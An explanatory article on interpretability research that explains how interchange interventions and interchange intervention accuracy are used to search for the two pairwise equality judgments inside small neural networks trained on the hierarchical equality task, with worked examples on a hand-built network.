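# Finding the two equality judgments inside networks trained on hierarchical equality

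## The hierarchical equality task and the networks trained on it

Hierarchical equality is a task about four objects, taken as two pairs. The answer is "true" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither, and "false" if they match in only one. Psychologists first used the task to study abstract thought in animals and children. It has since become a test case in interpretability, the study of what trained neural networks compute internally. Networks can learn the task, and an obvious way to solve it is to judge whether each pair matches, then compare the two judgments. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, trained a network on the task and searched for the two judgments inside it. Other researchers have since repeated the search on their own networks, with other methods as well as the original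 one.

### The task

Call the objects w, x, y and z. The answer is the truth value of

(w = x) = (y = z)

where the equals signs inside the brackets compare objects and the one in the middle compares two truth values. The comparison w = x is the left equality, and y = z is the right equality. If the same letter stands for the same object, there are four kinds of input:

| Input | Left equality | Right equality | Answer |
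|---|---|---|---|
| AABB | true | true | true |
| ABCD | false | false | true |
| AABC | true | false | false |
| ABCC | false | true | false |

The answer depends on whether the objects in each pair match, not on which objects they are. Logicians call the function in the last column the biconditional, and engineers call it XNOR. If the four kinds of input are equally common, neither equality predicts the answer on its own, so someone who knows only that the left pair matches can guess correctly no more than half the time.

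### From chimpanzees to neural networks

Research on animal cognition distinguishes first-order relations, such as whether two items are the same, from relations between relations, as *Same/Different Concept Learning by Capuchin Monkeys in Matching-to-Sample Tasks* explains. Hierarchical equality is a relation between relations. David Premack introduced the task in 1983 and suggested that the ability to solve it might be a form of symbolic abstraction that only language makes possible. Most experiments use a variant called relational match-to-sample. The participant sees a sample pair, such as two diamonds, and chooses between two smiling faces and a smiling face next to a frowning one. The two smiling faces are correct because they match each other, as the diamonds do, even though the sample contains no faces.

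The evidence from animals is somewhat inconsistent. Roger Thompson, David Oden and Sarah Boysen reported in 1997 that chimpanzees succeeded if they had first trained on plain same/different judgments and failed if they hadn't. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) lists humans and chimpanzees as the species that succeed, and adds that children as young as two do so only with some explicit symbolic help. Yet Smirnova and colleagues reported in 2015 that crows succeeded after training on simpler tasks. Researchers still use the method with children. *Relational Reasoning Across Cultures*, which compares South Korea, the United States and China, uses a task in which certain pairs of blocks make music play. The blocks in the test never appear in training, so the child has to carry over the relation rather than the objects.

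The task mattered for neural networks because Marcus and colleagues in 1999, and Marcus again in 2001, had argued that standard networks could not learn a general notion of sameness, one that extends to objects absent from training. They concluded that a network needs built-in symbolic operators. An ordinary network multiplies and adds numbers, and nothing in its design stands for "same". If such a network solved the task, built-in symbols could not be necessary for this kind of reasoning.

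Geiger, Carstensen and colleagues (2020), in *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks*, revisited the question and traced the earlier failures to how experimenters had represented objects to the networks. In the extreme case, each object had its own input slot, set to 1 for that object and 0 for all others. A new object switches on a slot that was zero throughout training. Training never changed the weights (the adjustable multipliers) attached to that slot, so the network's response is arbitrary. Geiger and colleagues instead gave each object a list of random numbers, so every object used every slot. They tested the networks only on objects that had not appeared in training.

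Under these conditions, a network with two hidden layers (intermediate stages between input and output) learned hierarchical equality from a little over 20,000 examples. With one hidden layer, it took nearly 100,000. Plain equality between two objects took upwards of 1,000. People in similar experiments typically see dozens or hundreds of examples, so the result is a weak account of how humans learn. It also comes from the best configuration in a wide search, so it shows that such networks can learn the task but not that any given one will.

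In a further experiment, the researchers trained a network on plain equality alone, then used the same trained weights three times, once on each pair and once to compare the two results. This arrangement beat chance with no training on hierarchical equality and came close to perfect within 2,000 examples. The researchers built the two pairwise judgments into this arrangement, but not into the ordinary network with two hidden layers. That network's success does not show whether the judgments arose during training.

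### The network and its training

A neuron in an artificial network multiplies each number in its input list by a weight, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and applies a simple function to the total. The result is the neuron's activation for that input. A layer is a set of neurons that take the same input list, and their activations form the input list for the next layer. The networks here use the function ReLU(n) = max(0, n), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Without such a function between layers, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single round of multiplying and adding, which cannot compute the biconditional.

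Two neurons are enough to check whether two numbers, a and b, are equal. One computes ReLU(a − b) and the other computes ReLU(b − a). For a = 0.7 and b = 0.2, the activations are 0.5 and 0. Both activations are zero only if a equals b, and their sum is the distance between the two numbers.

In the 2023 study by Geiger and colleagues, each object is a random vector, which is to say a list of random numbers. In the standard setting the list has four numbers, so four objects laid end to end make an input of 16. Three ReLU layers of 16 neurons each follow. (The study also reports results for layers of 32 neurons.) Geiger, in *Intro to Distributed Alignment Search (DAS)*, a public tutorial that rebuilds the experiment, has this arrangement:

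h₁ = ReLU([w; x; y; z] W₁ + b₁)

h₂ = ReLU(h₁ W₂ + b₂)

h₃ = ReLU(h₂ W₃ + b₃)

output = softmax(h₃ W₄ + b₄)

Each W is a table of weights, each b is a list of biases, and h₁, h₂ and h₃ are the activations of the three layers. The last step produces one score for "true" and one for "false". Softmax turns these scores into probabilities, and the more probable label is the network's answer. With 16 neurons per layer, the network has 850 weights and biases in total.

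Training starts from random weights and adjusts them in small steps to reduce the error on labelled examples. Two random vectors are almost never equal, so a program that drew all four objects independently would almost always produce ABCD. The tutorial's program therefore picks one of the four kinds of input at random and copies vectors where the pattern requires a match. The 2023 study likewise balanced its data between "true" and "false". The network receives only the final label as feedback, never the correct value of the left or right equality.

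The original network trained on 1.92 million examples for 10 epochs (passes through the data) and reached 100% accuracy on both the training data and vectors not in that data. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained their own networks of the same shape to above 99%. The tutorial's network, trained on about 1.05 million examples, reached 97.9% after one epoch and 99.6% after three, which the tutorial describes as "perfect".

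A ReLU network's output changes continuously with its input, so the network will generally treat two distinct vectors as the same if they are close enough together. Random draws seldom produce such pairs, so these figures are unlikely to reflect this limit. The network has probably learned a very sharp approximation to equality, which seems good enough for studying how it gets from objects to answer.

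### Why perfect answers leave the procedure open

One can write down weights that solve the task by the obvious route. Geiger does so in the tutorial. The first layer uses the subtraction trick on each pair, which yields a distance p between w and x and a distance q between y and z. The rest of the network computes

s = |p − q| − 0.999999 (p + q)

and answers "true" unless s is above zero. If both pairs match, p and q are zero and so is s. If only the right pair matches, q is zero and s is a millionth of p, which is tiny but positive, so the answer is "false". If neither matches, the subtracted term normally outweighs the other: p = 0.6 and q = 0.2 give roughly −0.4. This network labelled 100,000 examples without an error, and it plainly goes by way of the two pairs, because its author built it to.

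Other designs give the same answers without computing both equalities and comparing them. Geiger and colleagues (2025) describe a circuit that represents each of the four objects as a single 0 or 1 and has two inner nodes. One node computes the left equality, which the circuit never uses. The other computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and the output copies it. No node computes the right equality, yet on all 16 possible inputs the output matches that of a circuit that does compare the two equalities.

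Networks that differ internally in this way can behave identically. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a language model and a copy that has one additional neuron. The neuron's activation tracks a property of the input, but the neuron has no outgoing connections, so the copy behaves exactly like the original on every input. A quantity can therefore be present and readable in a network without affecting the network's behavior.

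A network trained on hierarchical equality might resemble the hand-built network, the odd circuit, or a design nobody has thought of, and any of these would score 100%.

### Three procedures that fit the behaviour

To test a guess about the inner procedure, researchers first write it as a causal model. A causal model consists of variables, a set of possible values for each, and a rule for each that determines its value from the variables feeding into it. Some variables are inputs, one is the output, and any others are intermediate. The tutorial's version of the obvious procedure has the inputs W, X, Y and Z, the intermediate variables WX and YZ (the two equalities), and an output that is true when WX and YZ have the same value.

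Such a model is more than a flow chart because we can override a variable, fixing its value while leaving all the other rules alone. For the input BBCD, WX is true and YZ is false, so the output is false. If we force WX to false, the output becomes true, although the four objects are the same. A causal model therefore predicts the output for ordinary inputs and also what would happen if an intermediate step came out differently.

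Geiger and colleagues compare their network with three such models, called high-level because they describe the computation without reference to neurons. In the table, L and R stand for the left and right equality judgments, and V for a stored copy of the first object.

| High-level model | Intermediate step | Final step |
|---|---|---|
| Both equalities | L = (w = x) and R = (y = z) | answer = (L = R) |
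| Left equality only | L = (w = x) | answer = (L = (y = z)) |
| Identity of the first object | V = w | answer = ((V = x) = (y = z)) |

Cognitive scientists widely assume the model with both equalities. The other models are included for contrast, because a good fit between the network and the both-equalities model would mean little if every correct procedure fitted equally well. The left-equality model is weaker than the both-equalities model because it leaves open how the final step handles y and z. A network that follows the both-equalities model therefore also follows the left-equality model, so a high score for the latter would be no evidence against the former. The identity model provides a sharper contrast, since in it the network carries the first object forward unchanged and makes every comparison at the end.

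The three models give the same answer for any four objects, so no ordinary accuracy test, however large, can distinguish them. Their predictions differ only when we override their intermediate variables. In a trained network, the equivalent of an override is copying activations from the network's run on one input into its run on another.

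## Interchange interventions and how they are scored

An interchange intervention uses two inputs, a base and a source. We run the model on the source, record the value of an intermediate variable, and then run the model on the base with that variable fixed at the recorded value. The procedure is the same for causal models and neural networks, though researchers often call it activation patching when they apply it to networks.

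An example for the both-equalities model uses BBCD as the base and ABCC as the source. Only the left equality is true in the base, and only the right equality is true in the source. The two equalities disagree in each input, so both outputs are false. The intervention copies the left equality from the source into the base run, which makes both equalities false. They now agree, so the output is true, even though each input gives false on its own.

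Swaps like this can separate high-level models that agree on every ordinary input. Suppose the base is still BBCD and the source is AACC. In the both-equalities model, copying the left equality replaces true with true, so the output stays false. In the identity model, which stores the first object, copying that object replaces B with A. The pairs are now AB and CD, which are both unequal, so the output becomes true.

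### The same swap in a hand-built network

The network that Geiger built by hand is a good place to try this out, because we know where it computes each equality. Each object is a list of two numbers, so there are eight input numbers. The first layer has eight neurons, which compute

h₁ = [ReLU(w − x), ReLU(x − w), ReLU(y − z), ReLU(z − y)]

Each of the four entries stands for two neurons, one for each number in an object's list. Neurons 1–4 depend only on the left pair and sum to p, the distance between w and x. Neurons 5–8 depend only on the right pair and sum to q, the distance between y and z.

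In the second layer, four neurons are always zero. The other four hold ReLU(p − q), ReLU(q − p), p and q. The first two add up to |p − q|, so the output step can compute the score s given earlier, |p − q| − 0.999999 (p + q), which is the score for "false". The score for "true" is fixed at 10⁻¹⁴, so "true" wins when s is exactly zero.

Suppose the base has two identical objects on the left, with y = (0.3, 0.9) and z = (0.3, 0.4) on the right. The source has w = (0.5, 0.2) and x = (0.1, 0.6) on the left, and two identical objects on the right. For the source, w − x is (0.4, −0.4) and x − w is (−0.4, 0.4). ReLU sets the negative numbers to zero, so the first four neurons hold 0.4, 0, 0, 0.4. We then run the base again with those four activations in place of its own.

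| Run | Neurons 1–4 | Neurons 5–8 | p | q | s | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0.5, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.0000005 | false |
| Source | 0.4, 0, 0, 0.4 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.0000008 | false |
| Base, with neurons 1–4 from the source | 0.4, 0, 0, 0.4 | 0, 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | −0.9999987 | true |

In the last row, |p − q| is 0.3 and p + q is 1.3, so s is 0.3 − 1.2999987. The answer changes from false to true, as it did in the high-level model.

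One success proves little, though, because copying the wrong neurons can produce the same answer. Suppose a researcher wrongly believed that neurons 5–8 held the left equality and copied those instead. All eight neurons would then be zero, so s would be zero and the answer would again be "true". A different source, such as one in which both pairs match, would expose the mistake. Copying the left equality from that source should leave the base's answer at "false", but copying neurons 5–8 changes it to "true". Researchers therefore need to test many pairs of base and source.

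Geiger ran 2,048 swaps on this network, with neurons 1–4 aligned to the left equality and neurons 5–8 to the right, and every answer was correct. This is expected, because neurons 1–4 depend only on the left pair, so copying them has the same effect as giving the network a new input with the source's left pair and the base's right pair. In the example above, the new input has the form ABCD, and we already know that the network labels such inputs correctly. In a trained network, each neuron may depend on all four objects. Copying some of the neurons can then create a combination of activations that no input would produce, so good performance on ordinary inputs doesn't guarantee the right answer after a swap.

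### Where the correct answers come from

Researchers score a swap against the counterfactual label, which is the high-level model's output under the corresponding intervention. They compute this label without using the network.

*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) gives an example in which the task is to add three numbers, X, Y and Z, and the high-level model has an intermediate variable P = X + Y. The base (4, 2, 8) has P = 6 and output 14. The source (3, 9, 7) has P = 12 and output 19. Copying P from the source into the base gives 12 + 8, so the counterfactual label is 20. (The paper's figure adds 3 and 9 to get 11, so its later totals are one too low.) A network unaffected by the swap would output 14, and one that switched entirely to the source would output 19, so 20 is fairly good evidence that the swap copied only P. Hierarchical equality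 has only two possible outputs, so a faulty swap is much more likely to produce the right answer by chance.

For each test case, a program generates a base and a source, chooses which variable to swap and computes the label. One case in Geiger's tutorial has this base:

(0.47, 0.35), (0.47, 0.35), (0.78, −0.83), (−0.56, 0.18)

and this source:

(−0.16, −0.94), (0.66, 0.24), (0.07, 0.95), (0.07, 0.95)

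The base has the form BBCD, and its ordinary label is "false". The source has the form ABCC. Replacing the base's left equality with the source's gives the counterfactual label "true".

A test case can also swap both equalities at once, taking the left equality from one source and the right from another. If the left equality is false in the first source and the right equality is true in the second, the label is "false" whatever the base is. In their experiments on the trained network, Geiger and colleagues chose at random between swapping one variable from a single source and swapping both from separate sources. Double swaps test whether the two judgments can be set independently. They aren't possible for the left-equality model or the identity model, because each has only one intermediate variable.

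The labels determine which hypothesis is tested. For example, labelling the same pairs of inputs with the identity model would test whether the network carries the first object forward. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026), which applies similar methods to language models, varied the input pairing and the answer key separately and concluded that the pairing alone is of little use.

### Interchange intervention accuracy and its ideal case

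Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the network and the high-level model give the same output. Write N(b, s) for the network's answer on base b after a swap from source s, and H(b, s) for the high-level model's answer after the corresponding swap. For n test cases,

IIA = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[N(bᵢ, sᵢ) = H(bᵢ, sᵢ)]

where 1[…] is 1 if the statement inside the brackets is true and 0 if it is false. For double swaps, s stands for both sources. If the source is always the same input as the base, the swap changes nothing and IIA is just ordinary accuracy.

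IIA doesn't measure how close the network's decision was. The base run in the table above outputs "false" by a margin of 0.0000005, and it would count the same if the margin were a million times larger. Researchers sometimes compare probabilities or raw scores instead, which would reflect such differences. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) treats all of these as ways to measure how closely a high-level model approximates a network. It defines IIA as an average over a probability distribution of interventions, so the result depends on how likely the researcher makes each swap.

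The ideal case is constructive abstraction, in which the high-level model is an exact simplification of the network. To define it, we need an alignment that assigns a set of neurons to each high-level variable, along with a function that translates the activations of those neurons into a value of the variable. For the left equality in the hand-built network, the neurons are 1–4. The function translates (0, 0, 0, 0) as "true" and every other pattern that an input can produce as "false". Let τ stand for all these translations together. The high-level model H is a constructive abstraction of the network N if

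τ(N with intervention i, on input x) = H with intervention τ(i), on input τ(x)

for every input x and every intervention i that has a translation. In other words, we can intervene on the network and then translate the result, or translate first and intervene on the high-level model, and we end up in the same place.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues show how to turn the hand-built network into the high-level model in three steps. First, they drop the neurons that no variable uses, such as those in the second layer. Next, they merge each group of four neurons into one variable. Finally, they merge values, so that (0.4, 0, 0, 0.4) and every other nonzero pattern become "false".

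Some activation patterns don't occur on any input. For instance, neurons 1 and 3 compute ReLU(w − x) and ReLU(x − w) for the same coordinate, so they can't both be positive, and no input gives 0.4, 0, 0.4, 0. An interchange intervention copies the four neurons' activations from an actual run, so it never produces such a pattern. This is one advantage over setting the neurons to arbitrary numbers.

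Constructive abstraction guarantees an IIA of 100%. With a small set of objects, one can check every case. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues use three shapes, which give 81 possible inputs, 6,561 combinations of base and source for swapping one equality, and 531,441 combinations of a base and two sources for swapping both. They provide code that confirms the hand-built network passes.

Researchers can't test every pair of inputs to a network that takes random vectors, so they test a sample. A score of 100% on a large sample is good evidence about similar pairs, but it isn't proof. *PLOT* (Chang, Datla and Goldfeld, 2026) likewise cautions that a high IIA doesn't by itself establish a constructive abstraction. This is partly because IIA compares only outputs, while the definition of constructive abstraction also covers the intermediate variables.

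Geiger and colleagues treat a score below 100% as the degree to which the high-level model is an approximate abstraction of the network. They add that ranking several high-level models by IIA shows which one approximates the network best. The ranking seems easier to interpret than the raw score, since it isn't obvious how good a score of, say, 80% is.

### Why a useless swap scores 50%

The raw number is hard to interpret mainly because the scale doesn't start at zero. Let L and R be the left and right equalities of the base, and L′ and R′ those of the source, and suppose all four are independent and each is true half the time. If we intend to copy the left equality from the source into the base, the correct answer is true exactly when L′ = R.

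The swap can go wrong in several ways. If we copy activations that have no effect on the output, the network still gives the base's answer, (L = R). If we copy the whole layer, the later layers receive the same input as they did for the source, so the network gives the source's answer, (L′ = R′). If we copy the right-hand equality instead of the left, the network gives (L = R′).

Changing one equality always flips the answer, and changing both leaves it alone. The correct answer therefore differs from the base's own answer if L′ differs from L, and only then. We can work out when each faulty swap happens to agree with it:

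| Equalities that differ between base and source | No effect | Whole layer copied | Right equality copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | correct | correct | correct |
| Left only | wrong | correct | wrong |
| Right only | correct | wrong | wrong |
| Both | wrong | wrong | correct |

The four rows are equally common, so each faulty swap, which is correct in two of them, has an IIA of 50%. A network that answered "true" after every swap would also score 50%, because half the labels are "true". A method that copies one unimportant neuron would score close to 50%. In a test of 2,048 swaps, a useless method would usually score between 48% and 52% by chance.

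The floor is 50% only if the test cases have the right mix. Geiger and colleagues balanced their datasets between the two labels, but on its own this ensures only that a constant answer scores 50%. A swap with no effect is correct whenever the base and source agree on the left equality, so its score depends on how often they agree. In the version with three shapes, if every input is equally likely, the left pair matches one time in three. The base and source then agree with probability

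(1/3)² + (2/3)² = 5/9

and a swap with no effect scores about 56%. With independently drawn random vectors, which almost always give ABCD, it would score almost 100%.

### Sensitivity and invariance

Even when the floor is 50%, the same IIA can describe quite different results. Half the swaps should change the output and half should leave it as it was. If S is the accuracy on swaps that should change the output and I is the accuracy on the others, then

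IIA = ½S + ½I

One of the first-layer scores that Geiger and colleagues report, for swaps of a single direction per equality, is 0.88. Suppose the network gives the right answer after every swap that should leave the output alone. Then I = 1 and

S = 2 × 0.88 − 1 = 0.76

so about one in four of the swaps that should change the output fails to do so. That is considerably worse than 0.88 suggests. The reverse is also possible, with S = 1 and I = 0.76, and so is 0.88 on both. The problems would be different, since a low S suggests that the swap often fails to carry the judgment across, while a low I suggests that it brings along something it shouldn't.

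Chang and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by reporting two accuracies for each variable. Sensitivity is the accuracy on pairs where the source and base have different values of the variable, and invariance is the accuracy on pairs where they have the same value. They developed these tests for PLOT, a method of locating high-level variables in a network. For hierarchical equality, they used four test sets of 1,000 pairs, with a sensitivity set and an invariance set for each of the two equalities. They object to earlier studies that mixed the two types of pair, because a method that has found nothing can get a perfect score if nearly all the pairs test invariance.

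A swap with no effect shows up in the split as 0% sensitivity and 100% invariance. The split doesn't distinguish between the other two faulty swaps in the table. If the source's right-hand equality is still equally likely to be true or false, copying the whole layer and copying the wrong equality both give 50% sensitivity and 50% invariance. Telling them apart requires looking at all four rows of the table separately. Averaging the two accuracies also brings back the original problem, since a swap with no effect still averages 50%.

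If a swap doesn't change the variable, the answer should stay the same. Testing for this invariance shows whether the later layers respond only to the judgment, or also to details of the objects that produced it. In the hand-built network, the test is trivial if both left pairs match, because the swap replaces zeros with zeros. But if both left pairs are mismatched, the swap can replace one nonzero pattern with a very different one. For example, the distance p might go from 0.8 to 2.

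Sensitivity is unusually easy to interpret in hierarchical equality because changing one equality always changes the answer. In a task where the answer was "true" only when both pairs matched, changing the left equality would make no difference whenever the right pair was mismatched, so a swap with no effect would pass some of the sensitivity tests. Double swaps cause a similar problem even in hierarchical equality, because changing both equalities leaves the answer unchanged.

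### Which code means "same"

Suppose we replace both variables in the high-level model with their opposites, so that the left variable is true if w and x differ and the right variable is true if y and z differ. The answer is still "true" when the two variables agree, because

(L = R) has the same truth value as (not L = not R)

The new model gives the same output as the old one for every input and after every single or double swap, so the two must have exactly the same IIA for any network and alignment. Agreement between outputs therefore can't show whether a given pattern of activations means "same" or "different", however many swaps we run.

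In the hand-built network, we interpret zeros in neurons 1–4 as "same" because we know matching objects produce them. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues make this a general rule, under which an activation pattern takes its meaning from the input that produced it. If the input has a matching left pair, the pattern means that the left equality is true. This convention seems sensible, but it relies on how the activations relate to the inputs rather than on how the output changes after a swap.

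We can't relabel the variables freely. If we reversed the left variable alone, every answer would be wrong unless we also changed the final step from "equal" to "unequal". The labels must also mean the same thing for every input. A network could use one code for half its inputs and the reverse code for the other half, always reversing both equalities together. Without interventions, its answers would all be correct. But copying the left equality between inputs with different codes would always give the wrong answer, so the network's IIA would be only 50% with bases and sources drawn at random.

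## Why neurons, singly or in groups, fail to isolate the two judgments

To run a swap on a trained network, we have to decide which activations to copy. This was easy in the hand-built network, because its author had put the left equality in neurons 1–4. Nobody has assigned roles to the neurons in a trained network, so researchers have to search. The obvious thing to look for is two separate sets of neurons, one for each equality. Geiger and colleagues call this a localist alignment, and they looked for one before trying anything more complicated.

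### Searching windows of adjacent neurons

Their program slides a window along a layer. If the window covers eight neurons, the program tries neurons 1–8 as the location of a high-level variable, then 2–9, and so on. It runs the swaps for each position and keeps the one with the highest IIA. If the high-level model has two variables, each gets its own window, and the windows can't overlap. The search involves no training, and it took 31 seconds to test 32 alignments. The best scores were:

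| High-level model | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both equalities | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Left equality only | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Identity of the first object | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.54 |

A useless swap scores about 0.50, so these results are weak. If every swap that should have left the output unchanged did so, an IIA of 0.60 means that only one in five of the others worked. The scores for the left equality are probably higher because the program had to place only one window and never had to pass a double swap. In the first two layers, both equality models beat the identity model, which suggests that the windows captured some information about the equalities. In the third layer, the identity model scores slightly higher than the model with both equalities.

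The scores may be wrong. The study reports exactly the same nine scores for the search in its other experiment, which used a different task and a language model with 768 neurons per layer. Nine matches to two decimal places are very unlikely to be a coincidence, so at least one set was probably copied by mistake.

The bigger problem is how little the search covers. There are about 600 million ways to choose 16 neurons from a layer of 32, and the program tested 32 alignments. At its rate of roughly one per second, trying all 600 million would take about 19 years. The smaller network is another matter. Sixteen neurons can be split into two sets of eight in 12,870 ways, if we count which set goes with which equality, and testing all of those would take under four hours. (Allowing sets of any size raises the number to about 43 million.)

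Adjacency is also an arbitrary way to group neurons, because their order in these layers doesn't affect what the network computes. We can shuffle the neurons, moving their weights with them, without changing any output. If we shuffled the eight first-layer neurons of the hand-built network, it would still have a perfect localist alignment, but we could find it with two windows of four adjacent neurons only if the left-pair neurons all landed in the same half, which happens in 2 of 70 arrangements. A trained network starts from random weights, so we have no reason to expect related neurons to end up side by side.

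Geiger and colleagues found better sets of neurons by rounding a learned rotation to whole neurons, reaching 0.73 for both equalities in the first layer. The window search is therefore evidence of little more than the failure of a crude method.

### Adding one neuron at a time

Sutter and colleagues ran a stronger search on their own networks. Their program starts with an empty set for each high-level variable and adds one neuron at a time to every set, choosing the neurons that bring the network's outputs after a swap closest to the correct answers. It stops when the sets reach a fixed size, which is one, two or eight in the reported results. The chosen neurons don't have to be adjacent. If the program tries every pair of unused neurons at each step, growing two sets to eight in a layer of 16 takes 744 tests.

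This kind of search is called greedy because it takes the best option at each step and never goes back. It can miss a set of neurons that are useful only in combination. It does remove the main objection to sliding windows, but whole neurons still did badly. Sutter and colleagues tried three kinds of alignment, using whole neurons, rotations and more flexible functions, and report that copying whole neurons "generally results in the worst performance." For the identity of the first object, their bar chart shows scores around 50%.

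Another experiment by Sutter and colleagues suggests that the search itself is not at fault. The task has six objects in three pairs, and the answer is "true" if the middle pair matches and at least one of the others does. One way to solve it is to compute two intermediate variables, "first and middle pairs both match" and "middle and last pairs both match", and answer "true" if either holds. They assigned 12 neurons of a network's second layer to each variable in advance, then trained the network on swaps as well as ordinary examples. When they analysed the trained network, they found an apparently perfect alignment with whole neurons in that layer. A rival procedure for the same task scored only about 0.75.

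So a network can keep its intermediate variables in separate sets of neurons, and the method can detect this. Ordinary training on hierarchical equality doesn't seem to produce this separation, although a greedy search can't completely rule it out.

### How much a single neuron carries

One neuron is usually too few to isolate a judgment, even where the judgment has its own set of neurons. In the hand-built network, neurons 1–4 are all zero for any matching pair, and they hold 0.4, 0, 0, 0.4 for the unequal pair used earlier, so neither neuron 2 nor neuron 3 can distinguish that pair from a matching one.

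Suppose the base contains that pair, and the two objects in the source's left pair are the same. Copying neuron 1 from the source replaces 0.4 with zero and leaves 0, 0, 0, 0.4. The sum falls from 0.8 to 0.4 but stays positive, so the rest of the network still treats the pair as different. Copying neuron 4 also leaves a sum of 0.4, and copying neuron 2 or 3 replaces zero with zero, so copying any one neuron cannot turn "different" into "same".

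The reverse swap sometimes works. If the base has a matching left pair and the source is (0.4, 0, 0, 0.4), copying neuron 1 or neuron 4 makes the sum positive and turns "same" into "different". Copying neuron 2 or 3 has no effect because both are inactive for this source, though they might be active for another.

We can work out how often such partial swaps succeed. Suppose each equality is true half the time, and each coordinate of a mismatched pair is equally likely to differ in either direction:

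| Neurons copied | Same to different | Different to same | Different to different | IIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 50% | 0% | 100% | 62.5% |
| The two for one coordinate | 100% | 0% | 100% | 75% |
| Three | 100% | 50% | 100% | 87.5% |
| All four | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If both left pairs match, every swap is correct. The judgment depends on the sum of the four neurons, and we control the sum only if we copy all of them. A greedy search would do well here, since each additional neuron raises the score. The best window score for the left equality in the trained network, 0.64, is close to the score for one neuron here. A score in the low 0.60s can therefore come from copying only some of the neurons that compute a judgment, though this doesn't mean that the windows captured a quarter of it.

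A single first-layer neuron is a poor detector of sameness, even with weights chosen for the task. If objects were single numbers between −0.5 and 0.5, a neuron computing ReLU(w − x + 1) would output exactly 1 for equal objects and some other number for unequal ones. But a first-layer neuron computes only one weighted sum of its inputs, so when objects are lists of two or more numbers, the differences can cancel. In the example above, w − x is (0.4, −0.4), and a neuron that adds the two differences gets zero, as it would for a matching pair. Unequal weights would distinguish this pair from a matching one but would fail on other unequal pairs. With random vectors, exact cancellation is rare, but near-cancellation isn't.

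Later layers don't have this limitation. In the hand-built network, we can read the left equality perfectly from the second-layer neuron that holds p, the distance between w and x. But this doesn't guarantee that copying the neuron's value will carry the equality judgment over to another input.

### Neurons that depend on both pairs

Suppose the base has p = 0.8 and a matching right pair, so q = 0, and the source has a matching left pair, so p = 0. Copying the left equality should give two matching pairs and the answer "true". If we copy only the neuron that holds p, the network computes

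s = |0.8 − 0| − 0.999999 (0 + 0) = 0.8

and answers "false". The term |p − q| comes from two other neurons, ReLU(p − q) and ReLU(q − p), which still hold their values from the base. We can't fix this by copying them as well, because they also depend on the right pair and would bring the source's right equality with them.

In fact, no set of neurons in that layer would work, and the same is true of the third layer in the trained networks. These layers feed directly into the output scores, which are weighted sums. Let D be the score for "true" minus the score for "false". After we copy some neurons from a source into a base, D is the sum of a part a that depends only on the base and a part b that depends only on the source. Now take a base whose right pair matches (a₁) and one whose right pair doesn't (a₂), along with a source whose left pair matches (b₁) and one whose left pair doesn't (b₂).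 For every answer to be correct, we would need

a₁ + b₁ > 0 and a₂ + b₂ > 0

a₁ + b₂ < 0 and a₂ + b₁ < 0

The inequalities in the top line add up to a₁ + a₂ + b₁ + b₂ > 0, and those in the bottom line add up to a₁ + a₂ + b₁ + b₂ < 0. They can't all hold, so at least one of the four swaps must fail. If the four combinations are equally common, IIA can't exceed 75%. The low neuron scores in the third layer are therefore not evidence that a better search would have found the judgments there.

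Earlier layers escape this argument, because a ReLU still follows. Neurons there can nevertheless mix variables in a way that makes copying them one by one fail. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network for a simpler task, which is to answer "true" if two inputs, each 0 or 1, are both 1. The network has two hidden neurons and no ReLU:

H₁ = x₁ cos 20° − x₂ sin 20°

H₂ = x₁ sin 20° + x₂ cos 20°

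O = H₁ + H₂ − 1.8

It answers "true" if O is above zero. The weights rotate the point (x₁, x₂) by 20 degrees, and the network gets all four inputs right:

| Input | H₁ | H₂ | O | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 0] | 0 | 0 | −1.80 | false |
| [1, 0] | 0.94 | 0.34 | −0.52 | false |
| [0, 1] | −0.34 | 0.94 | −1.20 | false |
| [1, 1] | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | true |

The hypothesis is that H₁ stores the first input and H₂ stores the second. To test it, take [0, 1] as the base and [1, 1] as the source, and copy H₁. If the hypothesis were right, the network would now have 1 for both inputs and answer "true". Instead,

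O = 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 ≈ −0.26

and the answer is "false". If we use [1, 0] as the source, H₁ is 0.94 and O is about 0.08, so the swap succeeds. The two sources have the same first input, and the outcomes differ only because H₁ also contains part of the second.

This is the only failure among the 16 combinations of base and source, so the IIA for H₁ is 94%, although a swap that did nothing would already score 75% on this task. The opposite assignment, with the first input in H₂, gets only 11 of the 16 right, so neither way of assigning one neuron to each input is exact.

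A different pair of coordinates is exact. If we rotate the hidden activations back by 20 degrees, we get

Y₁ = 0.94 H₁ + 0.34 H₂ = x₁

Y₂ = −0.34 H₁ + 0.94 H₂ = x₂

apart from rounding. Copying Y₁ from [1, 1] into [0, 1] gives Y₁ = 1 and Y₂ = 1. When we convert these back to neurons, H₁ is 0.60, H₂ is 1.28 and O is about 0.08, so the answer is "true". Changing the first input alone means adding 0.94 to H₁ and 0.34 to H₂. The information is all there, but each input has a direction that runs across both neurons.

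### Distributed representations

Geiger and colleagues trace this idea to Paul Smolensky, who in a 1986 chapter of *Parallel Distributed Processing* described representations in neural networks as patterns, meaning weighted combinations of neurons. He proposed that we may understand a network better if we describe its activations with axes other than the individual neurons. In a distributed representation, one concept can involve many neurons, and one neuron can take part in many concepts. A localist search can succeed only if the concepts it looks for use separate sets of neurons.

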